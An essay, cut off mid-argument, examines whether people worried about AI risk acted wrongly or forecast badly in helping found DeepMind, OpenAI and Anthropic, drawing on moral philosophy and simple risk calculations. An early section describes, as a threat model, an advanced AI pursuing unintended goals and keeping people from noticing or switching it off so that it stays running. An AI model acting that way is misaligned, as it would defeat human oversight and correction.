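# Bad Morals or Bad Forecasts? Why People Worried About AI Risk Helped Speed Up AI

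## The decisions in dispute and the reasons given for them

Since about 2010, people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic have helped found, fund and strengthen companies that now build it. Such people were involved early on in Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them gave safety as a reason, arguing that someone was going to build the technology and that it would be less dangerous if careful people were involved. Critics, some of them former colleagues, reply that the main effect was to bring the danger closer. The disputed conduct can be called safety-motivated acceleration, which means speeding up AI capabilities through acts that people justified as reducing the danger from AI.

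### Why speed matters to people who fear AI

People worried about AI risk fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human mind can do, and the more capable systems that might follow it. Developers build a modern AI system by training a large network on data until it performs well, but they cannot reliably tell from the finished network what it will aim at in a new situation. So a system can do well in training and still pursue something its makers never intended. When a weak system does this, people notice and retrain it. A system better than people at planning and persuasion might keep them from noticing or from switching it off, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays running. Others worry more that a company or government with sole control of such a system could take power that nobody could win back.

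The heads of the companies share at least some of this worry. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026).

Anyone who believes this has a reason to care how fast AI advances. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, and alignment research makes them do what people intend. If alignment research is the slower of the two, speeding up capabilities while doing little for alignment leaves less time to solve the problem and less time for governments to work out rules. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes the safety community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment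 over capabilities". The people in this dispute believe acceleration does harm, so they need a larger benefit to justify it.

### Five decisions

The earliest of the five decisions was Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. In 2010 Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues wanted money to build AGI at a time when few investors cared about AI. All three had a connection to Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and an early voice on the dangers of AI, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account that draws on more than 80 interviews. After the introduction, Thiel's firm put in about $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, invested later. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*,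 he wrote that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. DeepMind's founders believed that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. "I don't see this as a contradictory position," one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Times. Metz and colleagues don't give Yudkowsky's own motive for the introduction.

OpenAI was founded in response to DeepMind. Google had bought DeepMind for $650 million, after agreeing to keep its technology out of military use and to put its AGI work under an independent ethics board. The sale ended the stake Musk held as an early investor, and he did not trust Google's co-founder Larry Page with DeepMind's technology. In 2015 he and Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, set up a nonprofit lab. Altman's plan from June 2015, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk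 v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Much of this correspondence is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its founding purpose. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, so the verdict did not decide whether the founders kept their word.

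In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to estimate carefully how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

The fourth decision was a series of research choices about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made inside OpenAI between 2017 and 2022. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the main model is then trained further to give answers the second model rates highly. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Amodei, developed the method because it offered a way to teach a system wishes that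 nobody can write down as a formula.

They also wanted strong language models to use it on. Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Ngo writes that Amodei justified this largely as a help to alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the scaling strategy internally, while Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported it. This work is hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities because a model that does what its user asks is both better aligned and a better product. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

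Another defence of this work is that it reduces overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress, such as spare computing power, that developers could later use up in a sudden jump. If researchers leave easy gains alone now, the argument goes, developers will take them all at once later, when the systems are more dangerous. Christiano has made this case for RLHF, arguing that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be slower at first and more abrupt afterwards. Ngo objects that earlier work usually gives later work more to build on. The overhang argument needs some other limit, such as the supply of chips, to hold total progress back. Ngo complains that its advocates tend to assume such a limit without naming it, while other safety-minded people are working to remove it.

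Anthropic grew out of a dispute at OpenAI over money and control. Amodei thought that OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the lab too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. The company's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* gives a second reason, similar to Amodei's earlier argument for GPT-3, that researchers need large models to study how they go wrong. Before the end of 2023 Anthropic had taken $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to counter.

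The table compares the five decisions. Its last column gives what had to come true for the stated reason to hold, and is partly inference because people seldom wrote their forecasts down.

| Decision | What they did | Safety reason they gave | Forecast it relied on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind introductions, about 2010 | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who became the first major investor | Founders who understand the risks can guard against them | The founders would keep control of what they built |
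| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Musk, Altman and others set up a nonprofit lab | No single company, above all Google, should control AGI | A nonprofit could keep up with Google, keep its purpose, and not heat up the contest |
| Grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy gave money and took a board seat | A voice in OpenAI's safety and governance | The seat would carry real influence |
| RLHF and scaling, 2017 to 2022 | OpenAI researchers trained larger language models and taught them with human feedback | Alignment research needs capable models; early progress uses up overhangs | Alignment would gain more than capabilities did |
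| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers started a rival company | Tight controls, and strong models for safety research | A careful company could stay at the frontier, among the most capable systems of its time, and stay careful |

### The argument in four premises

Altman gave the reasoning most plainly in an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, which The Tech Emails Files lists among the documents in Musk v. Altman. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

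Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and Altman's email states only part of it:

1. Someone will build it anyway.
2. We would build or steer it more safely.
3. Our entry speeds things up little.
4. If the expected good exceeds the harm, we may do it.

The email doesn't include the premise about speed, which is odd in a proposal for a crash programme. It also leaves out the moral premise, perhaps because that seemed too obvious to mention. "Expected" here means the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

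The premises about inevitability, safety and speed are forecasts, and all of them depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person or group had not acted. Some invented numbers show how a small error in any of these forecasts can make a helpful action harmful. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the existing developers get to AGI first and 10% if a careful newcomer does, and that the newcomer, if it enters, has a one in four chance of getting there first. Entry then lowers the risk to 17.5%. If the extra haste caused by a new competitor adds one percentage point, the risk is 18.5%, still below 20%. But the risk without entry is 20% only if the others were certain to build AGI. If there was a one in ten chance that they would not have built it without the newcomer, the risk without entry was 18%, and entry made things slightly worse. If the haste adds three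 points instead of one, entry makes things worse even if AGI was certain to come.

Suppose the forecasts are right and the newcomer really does lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%. The newcomer is still helping to build something that, by its own founders' estimate, has nearly one chance in five of ending in catastrophe, and most of the people at risk never agreed to it. Whether lowering the overall risk makes that permissible is a moral question that better forecasts can't answer. So a bad result can come from wrong forecasts even when the principle is acceptable, or from a principle that should not have decided the matter even when the forecasts are correct.

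### Can people judge these forecasts about themselves?

Altman's own statements are evidence against the claim that AGI was coming regardless, at least on the same schedule. On February 3, 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to the text of the post in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside what respectable people would discuss, and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The press feature reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out that Altman may have been trolling. Yudkowsky told a podcast soon afterwards that he had cried over the creation of OpenAI. If Altman meant the remark, it implies that a few people affected the timing. His later recollection also supports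 this. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", when people were afraid even to talk to him about it.

However, large companies wanted AI researchers before OpenAI existed. In 2012 Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid against each other for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google won at $44 million. But the companies were paying for things like better image recognition, which is different from openly trying to build AGI.

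The forecast about speed has to allow for race dynamics, in which competing developers push each other to go faster and take less care. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, hoped in November 2015 that the lab would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Within three weeks Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind planned massive counteroffers to everyone on the new team, and OpenAI raised its founding salaries by $100,000 each. By February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped". These emails show how the founders felt and what they paid, but not how much sooner AI arrived as a result.

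Another reason was the founders' belief that their own lab would be safer. DeepMind's founders believed this, and so did OpenAI's, who saw DeepMind as the danger. Anthropic's founders came to think much the same about OpenAI. Each new lab could really have been safer than the one before, but the same pattern would appear if people routinely overrated their own good intentions. Ngo adds that when OpenAI's researchers reasoned that if they did not do something, someone else would, the most likely alternative was often another group of safety-minded researchers reasoning the same way.

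Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never been founded, so a person who wants to build AI can choose among many imagined alternatives. Ngo thinks that many people chose the ones that suited them through motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion they wanted and then finding arguments for it. If he is right, the errors in the three forecasts would tend to favour entry.

One view of the episode is that the moral reasoning was wrong, because no favourable estimate could entitle private groups to speed up something they thought might kill a great many people. A second is that the principle was acceptable but the forecasts were bad, because the founders and funders misjudged the race, the effects of openness and their own influence. A third is that ambition, money and the wish to matter biased both the forecasts and the ethics towards what people wanted. A fourth is that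 the decisions were sound, because others would have built AI at nearly the same pace and with less care.

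## The view that the moral reasoning was wrong

A critic who takes this view can accept all of the founders' forecasts and reject only the fourth premise, about expected good and harm. The critic has to say that even if the hypothetical newcomer would lower the chance of catastrophe, it should have stayed out, or that its founders should never have let such a calculation decide the question.

People usually put the complaint as "the ends don't justify the means", and they can mean three different things by it.

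They may mean that somebody used a harm as a means. In a stock example from moral philosophy, the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a bystander in front of it, so the plan fails if the train misses him. None of the five decisions looks much like that. The danger from OpenAI's systems was a side effect, and its founders' plan would have worked better if the systems had turned out perfectly harmless. The closest case is the overhang argument for RLHF, because there the speed-up itself is supposed to produce the benefit. But anyone who accepts that argument denies that the early speed-up is a harm, so the charge needs separate proof that it was one.

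They may mean that the founders broke a side constraint, a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would have better results. Here the rule would be against exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent. The charge requires only that the founders thought their product might kill people who had never agreed to the risk, whether or not anybody made use of the danger.

Critics may instead be objecting to how the founders decided. A naive consequentialist chooses each act by its estimated results. A sophisticated consequentialist also cares only about results, but thinks following rules works better in situations where people estimate badly. On this view, the founders went wrong by trusting their own estimate when they stood to gain money, power and fame.

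### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Anyone making one of these charges has to answer the excuse in Altman's 2015 email to Musk, that someone would build AGI anyway. Philosophers had argued about that excuse for decades, mostly using weapons research as the example.

The best-known case is in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total results for everyone's welfare, and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of living on his wife's wages is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whether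 or not George joins, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who will push the research harder. The older chemist makes the offer partly because that other man alarms him.

Williams thinks a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious. He objects to how the utilitarian gets there. If only the resulting state of the world counts, then I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and he thinks it leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own acts. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, and offers to let nineteen go if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses and the captain tells him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. He has intentions of his own, and Jim's refusal does not make him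 shoot. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's founders had stayed out and Google had then built something reckless, the people at Google would have chosen to do that. The founders' argument largely ignores that choice and treats Google's conduct as an event to prevent.

George's case fits some people in AI much better than others. It fits an engineer who took a job at an existing lab in 2020 that another candidate would otherwise have filled. William MacAskill (2014), a founder of effective altruism, examined career choice in terms of this replaceability. Altman, however, proposed starting a new lab rather than joining one that would run without him. For George's story to match, George would have to open a second weapons laboratory because he distrusted the first. Williams himself warned that examples like his arbitrarily cut off the alternatives. George can only accept or refuse the job, whereas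 the lab's founders could also have campaigned for regulation or funded alignment research with no frontier lab attached.

Williams's argument has a weak point here too. He is defending integrity, roughly the fit between what a person does and the commitments that make him who he is. That may matter a lot when one chemist's refusal changes little, but it looks small beside everyone's survival. A founder could say that his critics care more about clean hands than about living people. Williams discusses this reply as the charge of squeamishness. He answers that it works only on someone who already regards his moral feelings as mere discomforts to be weighed against other things. If the feeling is a thought that the act is wrong, calling it squeamish doesn't show that the thought is mistaken. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the thought is correct either. In Jim's case, Williams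 leaves open that Jim should shoot and denies only that this is obvious. So he gives a reason to think that the fourth premise leaves something out, but he doesn't show that it gives the wrong answer when everyone's life is at stake.

Jonathan Glover tried to answer the excuse in consequentialist terms in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He describes a scientist who works on chemical weapons and agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worries that the excuse would justify almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen. Politicians still use the excuse. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* attributes a version of it to the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond,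 who was defending arms sales.

Glover rejects the obvious retort, "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to include the relevant facts. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as before. Leaving those facts out can lead to disastrous advice, such as telling one country in an armed standoff to disarm alone.

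Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses is free to do useful research, which the person who takes the post might never have done. Accepting would raise the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, while refusing on principle would lower it a little and let him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works slowly to delay the weapons, he has to deceive people for years, and Glover doubts that anyone can keep that sort of deceit from affecting the rest of his life. There are also spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others join them. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer buy it.

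These points apply more strongly to the founders of AI labs than to the chemist. Glover says that an obscure scientist's refusal may change nothing, while Bertrand Russell's might change a great deal, and Musk and Altman were closer to Russell's position. The excuse also works only if one harm replaces another, and OpenAI did not replace DeepMind, which carried on. But this second objection depends on whether entry speeds things up. Glover does not refute the fourth premise, but he shows how much the calculation of consequences has to include.

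Another of Glover's examples bears on the word "little" in the third premise. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a small contribution to a harm that comes in degrees counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. With about eight billion people alive, a lab that adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies has added 80 million expected deaths. A larger benefit may outweigh those deaths, but the founders can't ignore them just because their share of the acceleration was small.

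### Risk without consent

The hypothetical new lab has a 25% chance of reaching AGI first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so it runs a 2.5% risk of building the system that kills everyone. The side-constraint objection is that the lab would impose this risk without the consent of the people who would die.

Ordinary morality doesn't forbid all risks to people who haven't agreed to them, since every driver imposes some, so a rule against such risks needs a threshold. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, suggests roughly where one might lie in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He uses the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations before the test showed that it wouldn't. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but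 thinks a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too much. He also wants benefits well above costs, perhaps ten times as large, in case the estimates are wrong. He wants independent review too, and a decision that rests on as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow. The newcomer fails both numerical tests. A 2.5% chance is 25 times the one Saunders would probably have refused in 1945, and the newcomer gains two and a half points of safety for each point of added haste, not ten.

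Saunders also heard the fourth premise in its plainest form. OpenAI was drafting a framework for dangerous capabilities, and an early draft did not rule out releasing systems in the "Critical" category, which included ones that could cause millions of deaths. A senior executive asked whether one couldn't imagine a situation in which one would want to release such a system. Saunders took the question to mean that OpenAI should be free to release something that endangered the world if OpenAI thought that was right. He and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. The chief executive kept the main say over whether it had done so.

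Two members of LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety argue, disputed whether a moral rule forbids Anthropic's plan. The critic, who helps run the forum, argued that building a doomsday machine is wrong in the way that murder is, even if other people are building one too. He said that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you may not kill Bob yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work. His opponent, who defended plans broadly like Anthropic's without vouching for everything the company does, replied that if you refuse to murder Bob, Bob lives, but if you refuse to build AGI, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway. He thought a better comparison was a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal illness.

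The critic answered that a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even when the odds favour the operation. He also denied that the world was like a dying patient, since governments could ban large training runs. He added that a general who is sure that war is inevitable will never hold himself responsible for starting one.

The point about Bob does weaken a rule modelled on murder, because murder leaves the victim worse off, whereas the founders expected their actions to leave the public better off. It weakens a rule about consent less, since a patient may refuse an operation that would help him. Doctors do operate without asking when the patient is unconscious and delay would kill him. But in 2015 the public could have answered, and few people thought AGI was so close that there was no time to ask. In Williams's story, the condemned villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's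 offer, which helps a good deal to make shooting seem permissible. The founders of the AI companies had no such request from the public.

It is harder to say what asking for consent would involve. The opponent pointed out that governments often fail to express what informed citizens want, and that countries keep nuclear weapons without the consent of the people a nuclear war would kill. He would not want one country to disarm alone. The critic eventually named two conditions under which building might be no worse than morally murky. A company could announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, tell the public to shut down the whole industry, and lobby seriously for that. Or it could commit itself never to develop frontier capabilities and bind its employees not to do so elsewhere. He thought no existing project resembled either. His opponent took this as a concession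 that good enough reasons could justify building, which left them disagreeing only about how good the reasons had to be. Another member objected that a public plea to be stopped is closer to a request for consent than to one more benefit to be weighed. By that standard, the statement that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed in 2023 goes part of the way towards asking for consent, because they told the public about the risk but did not ask to be stopped.

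In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin expects that most people would be furious to hear that other companies were already risking everyone's lives and that Anthropic had added only a little to the risk. That is a guess about public opinion, but the excuse does sound much worse when you imagine saying it to a stranger.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed AI safety for years, tried to work out where rules like this come from in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). The best formula he can find forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against them has broken down so far that anyone who keeps it would lose to those who don't. This allows Ukraine to keep an army. He concludes that it also allows people to support the least irresponsible AI lab, because AI companies now have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars, and hardly any norm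 is left to break. He admits that the same reasoning would excuse a man who becomes a concentration camp guard because he expects to be 10% less brutal than his colleagues.

Alexander applied his formula to the present. It gives a harsher answer for earlier years, when almost nobody was openly trying to build AGI. It therefore counts more against DeepMind's first backers and OpenAI's founders than against Anthropic's founders, who joined a race already under way. But most people in 2010 left AGI alone because they thought it was impossible, so it isn't clear that there was a norm to break.

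*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that such a rule can bind only people who themselves believe that the lab is likely to do great harm. Otherwise the accuser is just restating a disagreement about the facts. If so, a researcher who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense breaks no rule by building AGI, while a founder who fears extinction does. This is uncomfortable because it means less blame for the careless. But people judge other cases the same way. For example, they blame a man more for pulling the trigger if he thought the gun was loaded.

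### Yudkowsky's case for rules

In 2008, two years before he introduced Hassabis to Thiel, Yudkowsky published *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a well-known argument against trusting one's own calculations. He guesses that people who overthrow corrupt rulers sincerely believe they are better, and that power then corrupts them too, without their having planned it, because their ancestors behaved the same way and left descendants. More generally, he suggests, people may have evolved to do something for the group's sake and then, once they are doing it, turn it to their own advantage.

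If taking power seems to you like a selfless act, that is weak evidence that it would be one. Examining the impression more closely won't help, because you would be using the same faulty judgment, and its conclusions feel like plain facts. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware. His remedy is to work out what the faulty behaviour looks like and forbid it: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when that would be good for the tribe. He deliberately includes cases where cheating really would help, because if the rule covered only cases where it seemed to help, people would answer that in their case it really would.

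He then says a person could reply to the philosopher with the train that no human can be certain both that the killing will save five and that nothing else will, though it would be right to kill one to save five in a society of AIs with no tendency to be corrupted by power. Yudkowsky admits that this looks like a dodge, because life does force such choices on people. Any legal system, for example, embodies some answer to how many innocent people it may jail to catch the guilty. He still keeps the rule for humans.

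He also imagines creatures with the opposite fault, who overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm others. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen. The rule against bad means therefore corrects for a bias, and what it should forbid depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky accepts this and describes the principle as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up".

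His rule does not obviously condemn anyone in this dispute. His examples are cheating, murder, and stealing from banks to pay for altruistic projects, and introducing a scientist to an investor or founding a lab is none of these. The reasoning behind the rule applies more widely, because it gives grounds to suspect any plan to take power for the good of the tribe. Altman's plan to build the first general AI, for everyone's benefit, is close to such a plan, but the same reasoning would also make us suspect anyone who runs for office.

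In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart calls it rule worship to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good, even if the rule works in most cases. Yudkowsky would reply that people who stand to gain power don't know that their case is the exception. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that groups who conclude that their entry would help lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points when they are right and raise it by 3 when they are wrong. A rule against entry does better if they are right less than two-thirds of the time, and worse if they are right more often.

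The sophisticated consequentialist's objection is therefore itself a forecast that calculations of this kind, done by people in this position, tend to come out wrong. If the forecast is correct, the founders misjudged their own reliability, much as they may have misjudged the race. Proof that their estimates were sound would answer this objection but not the complaint that they had no right to impose the risk, so the side constraint is the only purely moral diagnosis of the three. People easily shift from one objection to the other. When his opponent pressed him, the LessWrong critic defended his rule against doomsday machines partly by arguing that nobody can foresee the knock-on effects of breaking rules. That argument is close to Yudkowsky's and does not rely on consent. Ngo's complaint in *What just happened?* is also about how consequentialist arguments are used, since he objects that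 safety people almost never called out their misuse.

Glover approached the same danger differently. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on his paper, he considers what would happen if people generally believed that acts that seem wrong are fine whenever they make no difference. They would use the belief to excuse terrible things. One way to avoid this is esoteric morality, in which the few people who can be trusted with the truth keep it to themselves. Founders of AI companies can't keep their argument secret, because they have to persuade investors and staff, who can then use it to start another company.

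The objection that people trusted a calculation also holds only if they made one. In his emailed proposal to Musk, Altman left out the effect on the speed of AI development, which anyone who took the fourth premise seriously would have had to estimate first. If that email is representative, OpenAI's founders can hardly have gone wrong by following consequentialism too faithfully.

### The comparison with FTX

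Sam Bankman-Fried is the usual example of someone who let ends justify means. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to effective altruist causes, and used his customers' deposits to prop up his own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Between 10 and 13 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, four posts on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Yudkowsky's essay. One had a title calling fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable.

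Bankman-Fried broke an old and ordinary rule that you may not spend money others have left with you for safekeeping. His customers relied on that rule, and he could have kept it without any view about expected value. The LessWrong critic drew a parallel with AI. He said that Bankman-Fried, if asked where FTX went wrong, might talk about his dealings with a rival exchange or the US government, when the plain answer is that he took the deposits. The critic also said that if AI ends in disaster, people of the same mindset will talk about how one company should have handled another, even though the cause was that they raced.

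The parallel holds only if "don't race to build AGI" has the same standing as "don't steal". One commenter on Ngo's retrospective thought it did, and listed not founding capabilities companies alongside not lying as five-year-old-level ethics. But five-year-olds know that lying is wrong because adults everywhere agree that it is. Starting a nonprofit AI lab in 2015 didn't break any law or cheat any customers. Another commenter observed that people disagree a lot about whether any moral rule forbids work on capabilities, and that a person can choose convenient rules as easily as convenient estimates.

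OpenAI's later conduct did conflict with ordinary moral rules. Saunders describes exit agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of equity worth millions if they criticised the company, and says that OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current staff. OpenAI took steps to undo them after they became public. People can object to these agreements whatever they believe about AI risk, but the agreements are a separate issue from the decision to speed up AI.

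Even in Bankman-Fried's case, it is uncertain how much moral theory contributed to the crime. *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* argues that effective altruism was not important to what happened, since FTX spent $210 million on naming rights for an e-sports organisation, more than it gave to the whole movement. Traders who had never heard of utilitarianism have used other people's money to hide their losses, and Bankman-Fried may simply have been afraid of exposure.

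A third commenter on Ngo's retrospective blamed utilitarianism for FTX but suggested other causes for OpenAI: disagreement about the crucial facts, the wish to be important, powerful or rich, and a feeling that AGI was inevitable. The distinction is reasonable. If utilitarianism played a part at FTX, it helped the founder break a rule that he and everyone else already knew. The only comparable rule OpenAI's founders might have broken is the one against imposing a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, and nobody has settled how large a risk that rule allows.

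## The view that the forecasts were wrong

People with the same aims and much the same ethics often took opposite sides in these decisions. Christiano and Amodei both wanted alignment to gain more than capabilities, yet Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the scaling of language models that Amodei led. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, was arguing about AI risk years before OpenAI existed, and he says he was one of the few who declined to invest in Anthropic. People who agree about what matters but disagree about what to do probably expect different things to happen. On this view, the founders and funders were entitled to act on expected good and harm, but they estimated them wrongly.

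### The calculation

Suppose a founder cares only about lowering the chance of catastrophe. If the new project stays out, that chance is r_other, the risk when one of the existing developers leads. If the project enters, it has a chance q of leading, and the risk in that case is r_us. Otherwise the others still lead. Entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds a risk a whoever wins. With entry, then, the chance of catastrophe is q × r_us + (1 − q) × r_other + a. Subtracting this from r_other gives the reduction in risk:

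net benefit = q(r_other − r_us) − a

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Chance that our project leads (q) | Risk if another leads (r_other) | Risk if we lead (r_us) | Risk added by a faster race (a) | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.005 |

The founder follows the same moral rule in all three rows, but entry lowers the chance of catastrophe in the top row and raises it in the other two. With the other values held at those in the top row, entry stops being worthwhile if a reaches six points, r_us rises above about 23%, or q falls below 10%. Nobody in 2015 could have measured any of these quantities to within a few points. The formula also assumes that somebody is certain to build the system anyway.

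Founders can't easily defend a project with a 30% chance of leading by saying it is too small to speed things up much. Such a project has to hire many of the best researchers and train systems as strong as anyone's, and its rivals will react. Suppose the added haste grows in proportion to the newcomer's chance of leading, so that a = kq for some number k. The net benefit is then q(r_other − r_us − k), so q affects how much good or harm entry does, but not whether it does good or harm. Entry helps only if the newcomer's safety advantage is larger than k. In the top row of the table, the advantage is 20 points and k is about 7. When a is 0.08, k is about 27. A founder who expects to have a large effect on who wins but almost none on how fast everyone goes is probably wrong about one of them.

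Ngo makes a related complaint in *What just happened?*. He compares arguments about small, well-judged contributions to AI with a fund manager's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. In both cases, he thinks, the difficulty is that other people's decisions depend on yours. Another member of the community took him to mean that people go wrong by underestimating their power. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an August 2026 reply to Ngo, raises the possibility that too few people with the right values worked in the labs to win any internal fight. Both could be true, since a person can have enough influence to speed up a race but too little to steer it. In the formula, that person has set *a* too low and the safety advantage too high.

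### Misjudging who is safer

The safety advantage, r_other − r_us, is easy to overestimate because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. Scott Alexander gave another reason to doubt it in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in December 2015, the month OpenAI launched. He thought that Musk and Altman worried too much about who would use a superhuman AI. In his view, if anyone had usable control over the first one, that would be far more than people had a right to expect. He preferred to picture a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't let that risk slow him down.

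OpenAI's founders could offer better intentions than Google's, or at least a promise to share the benefits. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, neither does much to lower r_us. Only more care or more skill at alignment would, and a new lab hurrying to catch up may have less of both. If Alexander was right about the danger, even a sincere and public-spirited founder could have a safety advantage close to zero.

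The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a mistake of this kind, by his own later judgment. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, not because he wanted money or fame. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

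### How unbiased people can still err towards acting

Rotblat's story comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that groups can take harmful steps too often even if none of them is selfish or biased. The problem arises when any one of several groups could take a step that affects everybody. Each group wants to take it only if it would do good overall, but some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic group thinks it worthwhile, even if the average estimate is negative. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

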